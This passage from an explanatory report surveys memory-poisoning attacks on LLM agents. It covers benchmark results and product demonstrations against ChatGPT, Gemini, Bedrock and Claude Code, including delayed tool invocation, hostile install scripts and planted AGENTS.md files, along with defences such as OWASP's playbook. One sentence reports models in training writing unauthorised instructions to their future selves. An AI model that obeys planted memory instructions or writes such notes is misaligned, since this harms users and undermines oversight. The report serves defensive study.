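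In the mixed runs, which are longer, the share of affected tasks fell over time on four of the systems. On Letta it stayed at around 15%, even when more than 30 sessions had passed since the attack. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found no general decline after up to five harmless interactions, but that is a short interval, and each test ended with a prompt chosen to bring up the stored rule.

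Results also varied with the model. Yang and colleagues repeated the single-domain runs on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, using the text they had refined on GPT-5.6-Luna. On GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the false content in every later session, but only 15.09% of later tasks were affected, compared with 46.26% on GPT-5.6-Luna. They tested no defences.

### What lowers the rates

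Most of these experiments begin with little or nothing in memory. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when memory already holds honest entries. They repeated MINJA, the attack that works through ordinary requests to a shared memory, on a medical-records agent. They used one pair of patients, one question and 50 versions of the attack text, on two small and fairly old models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. For each request, the agent retrieved the three records closest in spelling.

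With an empty memory, the agent returned the wrong patient's data in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama. With six honest records in place, two of them about the patient under attack, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. They rose again when the agent retrieved more records per request, reaching 38% and 27.27% at ten records. In that test, the memory started with six honest records and the attacker added four, so an agent retrieving ten records could get all of them.

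Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack, but six records are too few to establish that. The size of the memory may also matter less than how many honest entries resemble the victim's request. A new patient with no honest records might get little protection from millions of records about other people.

*MEMSAD* (2026) measured only whether the search returned MINJA's entries, which it did for 14% of requests with a synthetic memory and 58% with one built around Wikipedia passages. The paper attributes the higher rate to the second memory being more uniform in topic, so that off-topic entries diluted the attack less. But only 82 of that memory's 1,000 entries were Wikipedia passages and the rest were filler, so the factual questions in the test may have had few honest entries to match.

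*MemoryDojo* reports a larger test on newer models. Its mixed runs were done both with and without about 50 earlier conversations in memory. With those conversations, the share of later tasks affected was lower on every system, falling from 14.29% to zero on Letta and from 8.44% to 5.32% on Memora. The rate at which false entries were written to memory hardly changed. On A-MEM and Memora, the drop came mainly from the false entries being retrieved less often. On A-MEM, they were retrieved in 37.98% of later sessions, down from 69.99%. Even so, 45.16% of the Memora runs were affected at least once. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise found that existing memories made little difference to how often false entries were written on most models. Legitimate entries seem to protect an agent mainly by competing with the false one at retrieval.

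The software around the model matters too. In *Hidden in Memory*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to poison, storing only 6.5% of the agent-action goals. In *ZoneClaw* (2026), the same model ran as a computer-use agent and wrote the false content every time in six of eight settings. The attack then succeeded in 53% to 100% of trials, depending on the setting. These figures are rough because each setting had 15 trials, but chance cannot explain so large a gap.

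The two studies used different attacks and gave Claude different instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues gave it a shortened reconstruction of the system prompt from Anthropic's own product, which warns that stored memories may be malicious. When they swapped the set-ups between models, GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories under the Claude and Gemini set-ups. Claude still resisted most agent-action goals under more permissive set-ups, so some of its resistance probably comes from its training.

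In some products, a separate model reads the conversation and decides what to store. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five such models. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the attacker's memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%.

Newer models do better on at least one benchmark. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) tested two models without defences on MPBench. GPT-4o-mini wrote the false content to memory in 80.4% of cases and gave the attacker's answer in 49.8%. For GPT-5.6-terra, the figures were 21.9% and 26.7%. With an empty memory, the models gave that answer in at most 0.2% of cases, which confirms that the effect came from memory. But a recent model can still be easy to poison when the attack text is good enough, as GPT-5.5's 99.8% in *Hidden in Memory* shows.

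Better instructions can greatly reduce how often models save poisoned memories, but not reliably. On GPT-5.5, a short warning in the system prompt against saving memories from outside documents lowered the rate only from 99.8% to 94.6%. A longer warning, refined by an automated search, lowered it to 1.2%, but the rate rose to 15.2% when Pulipaka and colleagues let the attack adapt to the prompt with this warning. On Kimi-K2.6, the longer warning lowered the rate from 95% to 6.2%, but the adapted attack raised it to 64.6%.

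### Which figures can be compared

The term "attack success rate" refers to different events in different papers, and the totals behind the percentages differ as well.

| Study | Name of the measure | What has to happen | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Attack success | The instruction is in memory | All attempts |
| Dash and colleagues | Retrieval success | A later response follows the instruction | Attempts that wrote it |
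| Pulipaka and colleagues | End-to-end success | The entry is written, retrieved and acted on | All attempts |
| Yang and colleagues | Attack success | The agent acts in the session where it reads the text | All runs |
| Yang and colleagues | Behavioural reach | The agent acts in at least one later session | All runs |
| Sunil and colleagues | Attack success | A clean request returns the wrong patient's data | All trials |
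| *MEMSAD* | Attack success at retrieval | The search returns the planted entry | Victims' requests |

Labels for the separate stages are also inconsistent. Sunil and colleagues report that "injection success" on GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 26.67% once honest records were present. They attribute the drop to the agent selecting the malicious records less often, so the measure partly reflects retrieval. On Llama, where the rate stayed at 99.95%, they interpret the same measure as a rate of storage.

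Even when the stages of an attack are clearly named, multiplying their success rates may not give the overall rate. In *SAFE-Mem*, GPT-5.6-terra acted on the false content more often than it wrote that content to memory. The cases shared one memory, so an agent could act on similar content stored during another case.

Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the researchers change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Readers can compare the five memory systems in *MemoryDojo* this way, and can judge the effect of honest records from Sunil and colleagues' experiment. Averages over different kinds of attack are harder to interpret. *MemForm* (2026) counts success only over eligible queries. It calls its average a "descriptive benchmark summary" and not a unified estimate of risk, because its attacks assume different kinds of access.

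The most comparable measures across studies are end-to-end success in *Hidden in Memory* and behavioural reach in *MemoryDojo*, since both report the share of all attempts that led to harmful behaviour in later sessions. But *Hidden in Memory* tests the false memory on only one request, which the researchers chose to be related or unrelated to it, while *MemoryDojo* tests it on every remaining task in the run.

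Torres and colleagues found that their agents stored the false content about 98% of the time. They also measured the two later stages, retrieval and action, but used their own attack and choice of agents. Retrieval rates averaged about 94% on ChatGPT and DeepSeek but were as low as 57% on Gemini for agents that rewrite content before saving it. After retrieving a false memory, the agents acted on it about 60% of the time.

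Every figure also depends on the quality of the attack text. Pulipaka and colleagues compared their template with an earlier method that hides the false memory in an invented user review. In tests with the same documents, goals and definition of success, GPT-5.5 stored 4.2% of the false memories with the earlier method and 99.8% with their template.

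## What has been found in products and in real use?

Researchers have planted false memories in several widely used products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Code. There is much less evidence from real use. Microsoft has counted 50 attempts by companies to plant promotional claims in assistants' memories, and one security firm says it found a hostile instruction file on a customer's computer. None of these accounts identifies a person or company that lost money or data because of a poisoned memory.

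A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not that anyone is using it. Even when an attempt has been observed in real use, the assistant may not have stored the content or acted on it. The reports of the demonstrations below also omit how many tries each success took, so readers cannot compare them with the laboratory success rates.

### ChatGPT and Gemini

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, published several early demonstrations of memory poisoning on his blog, Embrace The Red. Soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, his post *ChatGPT* described how an attacker could write to it through connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. The user only had to let ChatGPT read the hostile material, which then made ChatGPT call its own memory tool. Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report, calling the problem a model safety issue, not a security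 issue.

In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a more damaging version, which he later published in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The planted memory was an instruction to display an invisible image from the attacker's server. The image's web address contained what the user had typed, so the app sent the user's words to the attacker when it fetched the image. ChatGPT used its memories in every new conversation, so the leak continued in chats unrelated to the original page. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a planted memory made ChatGPT stop working for the user across sessions. Such entries stayed until the user deleted them.

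OpenAI already had a check for unsafe web addresses, but at first only the web version of ChatGPT applied it. In September 2024, OpenAI closed the leak in the macOS app with version 1.2024.247. Rehberger pointed out that the fix stopped the data from leaving, but a website could still make ChatGPT store in its memory whatever the site's author wanted. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's memory considerably since then, so these results do not describe the current product.

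As a safeguard, Google's Gemini generally did not call sensitive tools while processing untrusted material, and this seemed to include the memory tool. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes an attack that gets past this safeguard by waiting for the user's next message. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini add to its summary an instruction to save certain facts if the user replies with a common word such as "yes". The summary ends with a friendly question that invites that reply. When the user answers, Gemini treats saving the facts as the user's own request. Dash and colleagues later called this method conditional command insertion.

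In Rehberger's test, Gemini stored that he was 102 years old and that he believed the earth was flat, and it gave the false age when he asked. A user could have noticed the attack, because Gemini shows a notice when it uses the memory tool and the condition appeared in the summary. Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask for explicit confirmation before it saves a new memory.

Rehberger told Google about the problem in December 2024, and OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) recorded the demonstration the following February. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low but did not rule out a fix. Rehberger promised to update his post if Google fixed the problem, and the post has no such update. Google had responded to his earlier findings much as OpenAI did. According to Techzine, it restricted the links Gemini could display, which kept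 data from leaving, but took no further steps against the delayed instructions.

The low rating is reasonable if few attackers try the method. It would be harder to defend by arguing that the method seldom works, because conditional commands often reached memory in MPBench, although that benchmark used other agents. Researchers later found more ways to reach Gemini. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, quotes a paper that demonstrated 14 attack scenarios through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The paper included permanent memory poisoning as one of five classes of threat.

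### A travel agent on Amazon Bedrock

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* examines a service that companies use to build their own agents, rather than a consumer assistant. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel-booking chatbot on Amazon Bedrock Agents and switched on its memory. When a session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise the conversation and adds the summary to the instructions for later sessions.

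The attacker has no access to the chatbot and must persuade a user to give the chatbot a link. Hidden text on the linked page imitates the format of the summariser's instructions. The chatbot's reply looks normal because the hidden text targets the summary the model writes afterwards. That summary lists the attacker's instructions under an invented heading, alongside the user's real goals. When the user comes back several days later to book a trip, the chatbot makes the booking and also sends the details to the attacker through its tool for reading web pages.

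Developers can keep these memories for up to 365 days. Bedrock normally gives each user a separate memory, so the attack affected only the person who supplied the link.

Amazon issued no patch, and Unit 42 agrees that the platform itself has no vulnerability. Amazon says developers can easily reduce the risk by turning on Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that includes one for prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off. It agrees that either Guardrails or a built-in check on user input can stop this attack, but it reports no run with either in place. Many attacks got past the filters that Dash and colleagues tested, so a defence that stopped this page might not stop a better-written one. Unit 42's chatbot had no real customers, so the demonstration also doesn't show how many companies run Bedrock agents without the filters.

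### MemoryTrap

Cisco found a route into the memory of Claude Code and named it MemoryTrap. It begins when a developer gives Claude the ordinary task of setting up a repository, a folder of code that often comes from someone else. Claude finds that the code depends on packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript software, and offers to install them. The developer approves the command and accepts a dialog about trusting the project.

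A package can run a script during installation. Cisco's script made three changes on the developer's machine:

- It overwrote the memory file of every project, including those unrelated to the repository.
- It changed the global settings for hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments. One hook now ran before every request and added its output to what Claude read.
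- It altered the command that starts Claude Code, so that automatic memory came back on even if the developer had disabled it.

The changes survived new sessions and reboots. They were especially powerful because the version Cisco tested loaded the start of the memory files into the system prompt, alongside Anthropic's instructions. Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude did so each time. Cisco then planted bad security advice. When asked where to store an API key (a password that one program uses to call another), Claude recommended putting it directly in the shared source code and gave no warning.

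Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by taking user memories out of the system prompt. The Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), published on 14 April, describes the problem as already disclosed and fixed. The fix is partial. Memories now carry less authority, but Claude still reads its notes in every session, and Cisco mentions no change to hooks. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, and therefore allows scripts running under that user's account to change settings and memories. It also said that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

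Anthropic has a point, because a hostile script with this much access could steal files without touching the memory. But poisoning the memory also gives the attacker a trusted assistant that keeps giving bad advice after the developer has deleted the package. The developer had given permission to install software and trust a project, but not to rewrite Claude's notes. A review gate that checked only what Claude itself saved would have missed the attack, because the script wrote to the memory files directly.

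The evidence for MemoryTrap covers a single machine. Help Net Security's introduction says MemoryTrap shows how one poisoned entry can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that carry out parts of a task). Cisco's own post demonstrates spread across sessions and projects, and mentions insecure practices spreading to teammates only as a possible consequence.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls MemoryTrap "a very real example" of the risk in its ASI06 category. The author co-leads that category and refers to the finding as "our recent Cisco research", so this is not independent confirmation.

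Cisco and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products, and Palo Alto's post recommends several of its own. The replies from Anthropic and Amazon make clear that the weakness is real. But the security companies could choose the set-up and the scenario, and a demonstration with the filters off makes a stronger case for buying protection. The makers of the agents have the opposite interest, because calling a report a safety issue, or an attack unlikely, makes an expensive redesign seem less urgent.

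### Promotional claims in links

The largest set of real-world attempts comes from businesses that want an assistant to recommend them. Microsoft (2026), in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some requests also included complete marketing copy for the assistant to remember.

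Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked through AI-related web addresses in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses, including health and financial services companies and one security vendor. Many could have started with little effort, because ready-made software for adding such buttons is freely available. Its sellers advertise it as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a website to rank higher in search results.

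Microsoft counted different wordings. It did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the claim or how many recommendations changed. The count may well understate how many companies do this, since a button on a website appears in email traffic only if somebody sends the link. It could also greatly overstate how often poisoning succeeds. Microsoft says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported in its own Copilot.

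The post includes a screenshot in which an assistant has stored a productivity website as the user's preferred source. According to The Decoder's caption, Microsoft made up the website for the demonstration. The screenshot shows that the method worked at least once in a test, but not whether any of the 31 companies succeeded.

Some later accounts have overstated the finding. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-written summary, gives the number of companies as over 50, which is apparently the number of requests. Microsoft also tells a story about a finance chief who clicks such a button and weeks later commits millions to a cloud provider. It labels the story hypothetical and uses a fictitious company name, but Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* retells it as something that happened.

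Even so, these attempts matter for anyone designing a defence. When the user clicks the button, the filled-in request reaches the assistant as the user's own message. Microsoft lists separating the user's instructions from outside content as one of Copilot's safeguards, but this would presumably do little when the outside content arrives as the user's instruction. The stored claim also reads like an ordinary preference. Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. The company sells security software, and its post includes search queries for its Defender product.

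### A hostile file and other recent cases

TechRadar reported in autumn 2026 (*AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*) that the firm Forever Security had found an actual attempt to install malware through an instruction file planted in a customer's Downloads folder. The file was called AGENTS.md, a name that coding agents look for when they start work in a folder. It looked like engineering notes but told the agent to install a malicious package and steal the tokens that keep a user logged in. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage.

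The firm could not establish how the file got there but assumes a compromised website made the browser download it. In the firm's own tests, the attack worked on both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It is unclear from TechRadar's account how far the customer's agent had followed the file, and the only source for the claim is one security company.

This is a borderline case of memory poisoning. The file would have affected every session that started in the folder, but the agent didn't write it, so no check on the agent's own memory writes would have caught it. The firm advises keeping approval steps switched on and never starting an agent in the Downloads folder.

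Two other cases from September 2026 are less closely related to memory poisoning. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports a demonstration by Check Point Research in which ChatGPT sessions from different accounts could exchange hidden text through a shared internal service. This path did not involve the user's saved memories, and OpenAI has closed it. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) relays OpenAI's disclosure that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries they used to continue long tasks. No outside attacker was involved.

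### Confirmed losses

No confirmed loss from memory poisoning appears in the press coverage of autumn 2026. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says that security researchers are still the main users of the technique, which gives organisations time to prepare. His assessment is easier to believe because most of the experts in the article work for companies that sell security products or services and would gain from a more alarming one.

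Chris Latimer, chief executive of Vectorize, told Help Net Security (*If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory*, 2026) that the stored memories of his own coding agents contained API keys, credentials and other sensitive information. He thinks an attacker could reach such memories by offering inexperienced programmers a plugin that sounds too good to be true, but he describes no case of this happening.

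The lack of confirmed losses is fairly good evidence against large and obvious ones, since many security companies are looking for a case to publicise. It is much weaker evidence against small or gradual harm. A customer who picks the second-best supplier on an assistant's advice has no reason to suspect the assistant, and the link that planted the advice may be weeks old. To confirm such a loss, an investigator would have to show that somebody planted the entry and that the agent would have answered differently without it. This requires records of where the entry came from and when the agent used it.

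## How does one unverified entry corrupt later actions?

A false entry in memory can affect every later request that matches it, and the agent may write new entries that depend on it. This can happen whether somebody planted the entry or the agent misread something.

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its support agent has stored a note that it accepts them for 90. The note may come from a customer's email or from the agent's misreading of the policy. Whenever a customer asks about returns, the agent can retrieve the note and give the wrong answer again.

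An agent might never remove a poisoned entry on its own. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread from agent to agent, restarted each poisoned agent five times. The planted text was still in the agent's instruction file at the end of every trial, although how often the agent acted on it again depended on the route of the attack. Each condition had only ten trials, but the result is plausible because an agent has little reason to edit its instruction file during ordinary work.

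### The agent's own output as evidence

The shop starts with one false note, but the number of false entries grows once the agent also saves what it did. After telling a customer about the 90-day period, the agent stores a record of the conversation. The next search returns both the note and the record, which look like two sources that agree. The record depends entirely on the note, but nothing in its wording shows this. Agents in the *MemoryDojo* runs made copies of this kind.

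OWASP lists this kind of spread as T5, cascading hallucination attacks. An agent produces plausible but false information, and its memory, its tools or other agents then reinforce it. In OWASP's sales example, an attacker slips false product details into a sales agent's responses. The details build up in the agent's long-term memory and logs, and the misinformation in later conversations gets steadily worse.

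OWASP's explanation of T5 doesn't require an attacker, although the name implies one. In another of its examples, one agent mistakes an anomalous financial transaction for a legitimate one, and later agents accept that judgement and act on it. The sales example would also fit T1, memory poisoning. The two threats overlap, but T1 mainly concerns how false content gets in and T5 how it grows. OWASP presents these examples as scenarios and gives no measurements.

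OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December. In the entry on memory and context poisoning, ASI06, it warns against feeding an agent's own outputs back into its memory, which it calls "bootstrap poisoning". Taken literally, this would rule out much of what agents store, since summaries, reflections and task records are all outputs. A workable version has to separate verified outputs from the rest. For T5, OWASP asks for a second validation of AI-generated knowledge before anyone uses it in a critical decision.

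### Summaries that lose the source

At the end of the month, the support agent summarizes its conversations. It may keep "returns accepted for 90 days" but drop "according to a customer's email", so the customer's claim reads as the agent's own knowledge.

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested a related effect, using hostile language rather than false claims. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 pairs of online discussions. The first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. Later agents had neutral instructions and saw a running summary along with the message they were answering. A separate program scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for a warning.

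Every summary passed, but the messages written after them averaged 0.141 in the hostile discussions and 0.001 in the others. Part of this 0.140 gap came from the message each agent was answering. When the agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, and the average across all the later agents' messages rose by only 0.012. The effect also varied with the model, and on Llama-3.1-8B the gap was about 0.015 without any defence.

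Clean-up worked much better before the agent summarised the text than after. On GPT-4o-mini, rewriting finished summaries that failed the filter left a gap of 0.086, because most summaries passed the filter and so were not rewritten. Removing hostile text before the agent summarised it reduced the gap to 0.0004. A false claim about returns is different from a hostile tone, but checking for one is also likely to work better before the summary, while the reviewer can still see the email and its sender.

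### Imitation of past tasks

Agents also copy earlier work, including its mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this without an attacker. They gave three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks each. One answered questions from health records, one planned driving routes for the next three seconds, and one identified attacks on networked devices. Each agent looked up similar past tasks and used them as examples.

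The researchers compared four rules for what to store after each task. The strictest rule, a stand-in for a careful human reviewer, kept only results that matched the correct answer. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every result | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
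| Results that a language model approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Results that matched the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

The first two agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, while the third performed almost the same. Approval by a language model greatly helped the health-records agent, but the driving agent performed worse with it than with its original memory. The last row is an ideal case, because a builder who already had the correct answers would not need the agent.

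Xiong and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This tendency increases both the benefit of good records and the harm from bad ones. They found the same tendency on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

To check whether errors in the records were responsible, the researchers repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. The agent immediately did better. Its advantage over the ordinary version grew with time when the agent stored everything or relied on a model's approval, as one would expect if each mistake makes later ones more likely. In a separate test, the researchers added errors to the starting memory and stored nothing new. Performance still fell sharply within 500 tasks, so retrieving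 bad examples is enough to do damage.

The same can happen with rules that an agent draws from its experience. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a faulty rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the system records the action, and the agent later derives from that record a new rule with the same fault. Deleting the first rule leaves both the record and the second rule in place.

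An experiment compared two versions of an agent that wrote itself guidance before a task. One version stored the guidance for later tasks, and the other discarded it after use. Both kept records of what had happened. On simulated household tasks, discarding the guidance raised the success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% for Llama-4-Scout and from 92.7% to 96.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. On an online shopping benchmark, the rates rose from 34.0% to 46.3% and from 47.3% to 54.0%, respectively.

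Keeping the rules was harmful in all four settings, but the loop is only one possible reason. A rule that was correct for one task may not suit the next. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou therefore traced which rules came from records made under earlier rules. They flagged a rule if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by 55 percentage points in the most extreme case. They describe this as an association and not as proof of the loop, since difficult tasks could produce the same pattern. They also don't report how many rules were in each group.

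### Shared stores and shared files

The shop's false note does more damage if several agents use the same memory. In an almost identical example of memory poisoning from OWASP, an attacker puts incorrect refund policies into the shared memory of a customer service system, and other agents rely on them, causing financial losses and disputes with customers.

Giving each agent its own memory does not fully solve this, because agents also read documents that other agents wrote. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates people who each have an assistant with a private memory. The assistants cannot message one another, but their users exchange files. One assistant reads a poisoned report and stores a claim from it. When its user later asks for an unrelated document, the assistant includes the claim. A colleague's assistant that reads the document may then store the claim too.

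The main test used 36 simulated workplaces and social settings, each with 3 to 12 assistants and one poisoned file. On GPT-5.6 Luna, 38% of assistants ended up with the planted goal in memory, and the chain reached a fourth assistant in 24% of runs. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 98% and 76%.

In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, assistants infected early on passed the content to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average later fell below one as uninfected assistants ran out. The spread was very uneven, with about 53% of infected assistants passing the content to nobody and the 20% that spread it most causing 69% of transmissions. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, so clearing a single assistant's memory would not have ended the outbreak.

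The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers tuned the attack text separately for each model, which took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and had infected assistants send their drafts to an outside service that restored the full text. Without such help, the content tends to weaken as it passes between agents. In *AgentWorm*, an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer after several models had rewritten it. The content stayed intact on routes that passed on an unchanged file or link.

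A short claim seems to survive rewriting better than an instruction to spread it. Of the assistants running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% stored the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instruction to pass it on. An ordinary false claim may not need such an instruction, because people already ask their assistants to put facts into documents.

### A reproduction number for bad entries

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The same idea gives a simple model of memory, with invented numbers for illustration. Suppose an agent retrieves a bad entry 10 times before the entry expires, and in 30% of those sessions it stores something derived from the entry that contains the same error. Then:

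R = 10 × 0.3 = 3

Each bad entry produces three more. If those three do the same, they produce nine, and the nine produce 27, for a total of 39 new entries after three generations.

Now add a check that catches a share c of the derived entries before the agent stores them. The remaining number is R × (1 − c), and growth stops when this is below 1:

c > 1 − 1/R

For R = 3, the check has to catch more than two thirds of derived entries. Halving the time before expiry also halves the number of retrievals, which reduces R to 1.5, so the check then has to catch more than one third. The last column below gives the average number of bad entries that result from a single bad entry, including the first. When the remaining R is below 1, this average is 1 / (1 − remaining R).

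| Retrievals before expiry | Derived entries caught | Remaining R | Eventual number of bad entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 3.0 | keeps growing |
| 10 | 50% | 1.5 | keeps growing |
| 10 | 80% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | none | 1.5 | keeps growing |
| 5 | 50% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.3 | about 1.4 |

PromptArmor, the best defence that Dash and colleagues tried, caught 42.5% of the attacks that read as plain facts or records. Most derived entries also read that way, so PromptArmor might catch them at a similar rate, which would stop growth with R = 1.5 but not with R = 3.

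The model leaves out the limits on growth. A search returns only so many entries, so the copies eventually compete with one another, and a system that merges similar entries slows growth further. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that the check is equally likely to catch every derived entry. A check that missed the original claim will probably miss restatements of it. For example, it could catch 80% of derived entries on average by catching every descendant of four false claims and none of a fifth. The fifth claim would still spread with R = 3.

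Stopping growth doesn't make the first entry harmless either. The agent may still retrieve it ten times and give ten customers the wrong answer.

### Expiry and partitioning

An expiry date limits how long an agent can retrieve a bad entry. However, if every derived entry starts with a full lifetime, the 90-day claim can outlive the original note for as long as the agent keeps restating it. A derived entry could instead inherit its source's expiry date, so that all the copies disappear together. This requires the system to record which entries came from which.

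Deleting records may reduce an agent's success less than one would expect. Xiong and colleagues tried removing records that their agents had rarely retrieved in a recent period. The memories shrank by 60% to 85%, and success never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. But this rule keeps the records an agent uses often, and a false entry that comes up every day is the kind most likely to spread. They also tried deleting records that had led to poor results. This raised the network agent's success from 63.33% to 67.67% when results were judged against correct answers, but success fell from 60.67% to 53.08% when a language model was the judge.

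Deleting entries by age would remove the frequently used false entry, but also true entries of the same age. The agent in *More Memory, Worse Agents* could discard its rules after one task because it kept the underlying records and could work out new guidance from them. But a user who mentioned an allergy once, a year ago, would have to mention it again, and might not realise that the agent had deleted the entry.

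Partitioning memory limits which sessions can retrieve an entry. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, a guide to building agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends dividing memory by session, user, tenant (usually a customer organisation), agent or group, and allowing access across these boundaries only as an explicit exception. In the model above, suppose the ten retrievals come equally from five users. If each user has a separate memory, only two retrievals can return the bad entry, and R falls to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 without any checks.

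Separate memories for each user would also block MINJA, in which one user poisons a store that others share. They would not protect a user whose own agent reads a hostile email. Separating memory by agent can help in that case. For example, an agent that reads incoming mail need not have permission to write to the memory of an agent that makes payments. Neither kind of separation covers shared files. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which some agents passed on their harmful goals through shared files after the researchers had switched off the memory tool.

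The drawback of partitioning is that agents and users learn less from one another. If a customer points out that the shop accepts returns for only 30 days, the correction stays in that customer's partition and the agent goes on misinforming everyone else. Partitioning by session alone would leave no long-term memory. AWS accepts that some sharing is useful, such as a store of product knowledge that every support agent can read, and advises builders to limit which agents have access to it. A false return policy in that store would reach all of them, so checking entries before they are written would prevent the most harm there.

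## What does the OWASP playbook tell builders to do?

OWASP's advice on memory poisoning also begins with checks before data is written to memory. Its catalogue of seventeen agent threats, *Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations*, contains six "playbooks", or lists of controls for builders to put in place. Playbook 2 covers both memory poisoning (T1) and cascading hallucination (T5).

### The status of the documents

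Builders follow OWASP's guidance voluntarily, since OWASP is not a regulator. It describes the catalogue as general information, not legal advice. About 40 people contributed to the catalogue, many of them employees of software and security companies such as SAP, Intuit and Palo Alto Networks. The seven reviewers included researchers from the US standards institute NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. Security companies also sponsor the project, though OWASP says sponsors get no special say in how it is run.

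Version 1.0 appeared in February 2025. Version 1.1 followed in December, together with the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list of risks that includes Memory and Context Poisoning as ASI06. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario call version 1.1 a "minor update" that aligns the catalogue with the new list.

They also write that the risks on the list "are not theoretical", and for ASI06 they cite an attack on Gemini's memory, presumably Rehberger's demonstration. Because there are so few confirmed cases, the guidance rests largely on what experienced practitioners think could go wrong, and a control's inclusion in the playbook is not evidence that it works.

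### Step 1: checks before storage

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides from January, gives a reason for starting with writes to memory. Builders increasingly adapt an agent through its memory instead of retraining the model. Risks that once belonged to a controlled training process therefore move into the running product, where no one inspects the material before the agent stores it.

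The first control in Playbook 2 is an automated scan of each candidate entry for anomalies. It fills the gap that Dash and colleagues found between an agent's decision to write and the write itself. A scan may well catch an embedded command. But suppose the shop's support agent is about to store a note that the shop accepts returns for 90 days, because a customer's email said so. That note is an ordinary sentence, and OWASP doesn't define what counts as an anomaly.

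The playbook also tells builders to attribute every memory update to a source and to let only trusted sources write to lasting memory. Under these rules the system would reject the note, because customers have no authority over the shop's policy. This can work where a scan of the wording fails, but only if the attribution is correct, so the software around the model has to label the email with its source when it arrives.

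OWASP also asks for cryptographic validation of long-term data. The system would sign each approved entry and check the signature before using the entry, to detect any later change. Signatures might have exposed Cisco's MemoryTrap script, which overwrote Claude Code's memory files directly, if the script could not also reach the signing key. They do not help with an entry that was already false when the system signed it.

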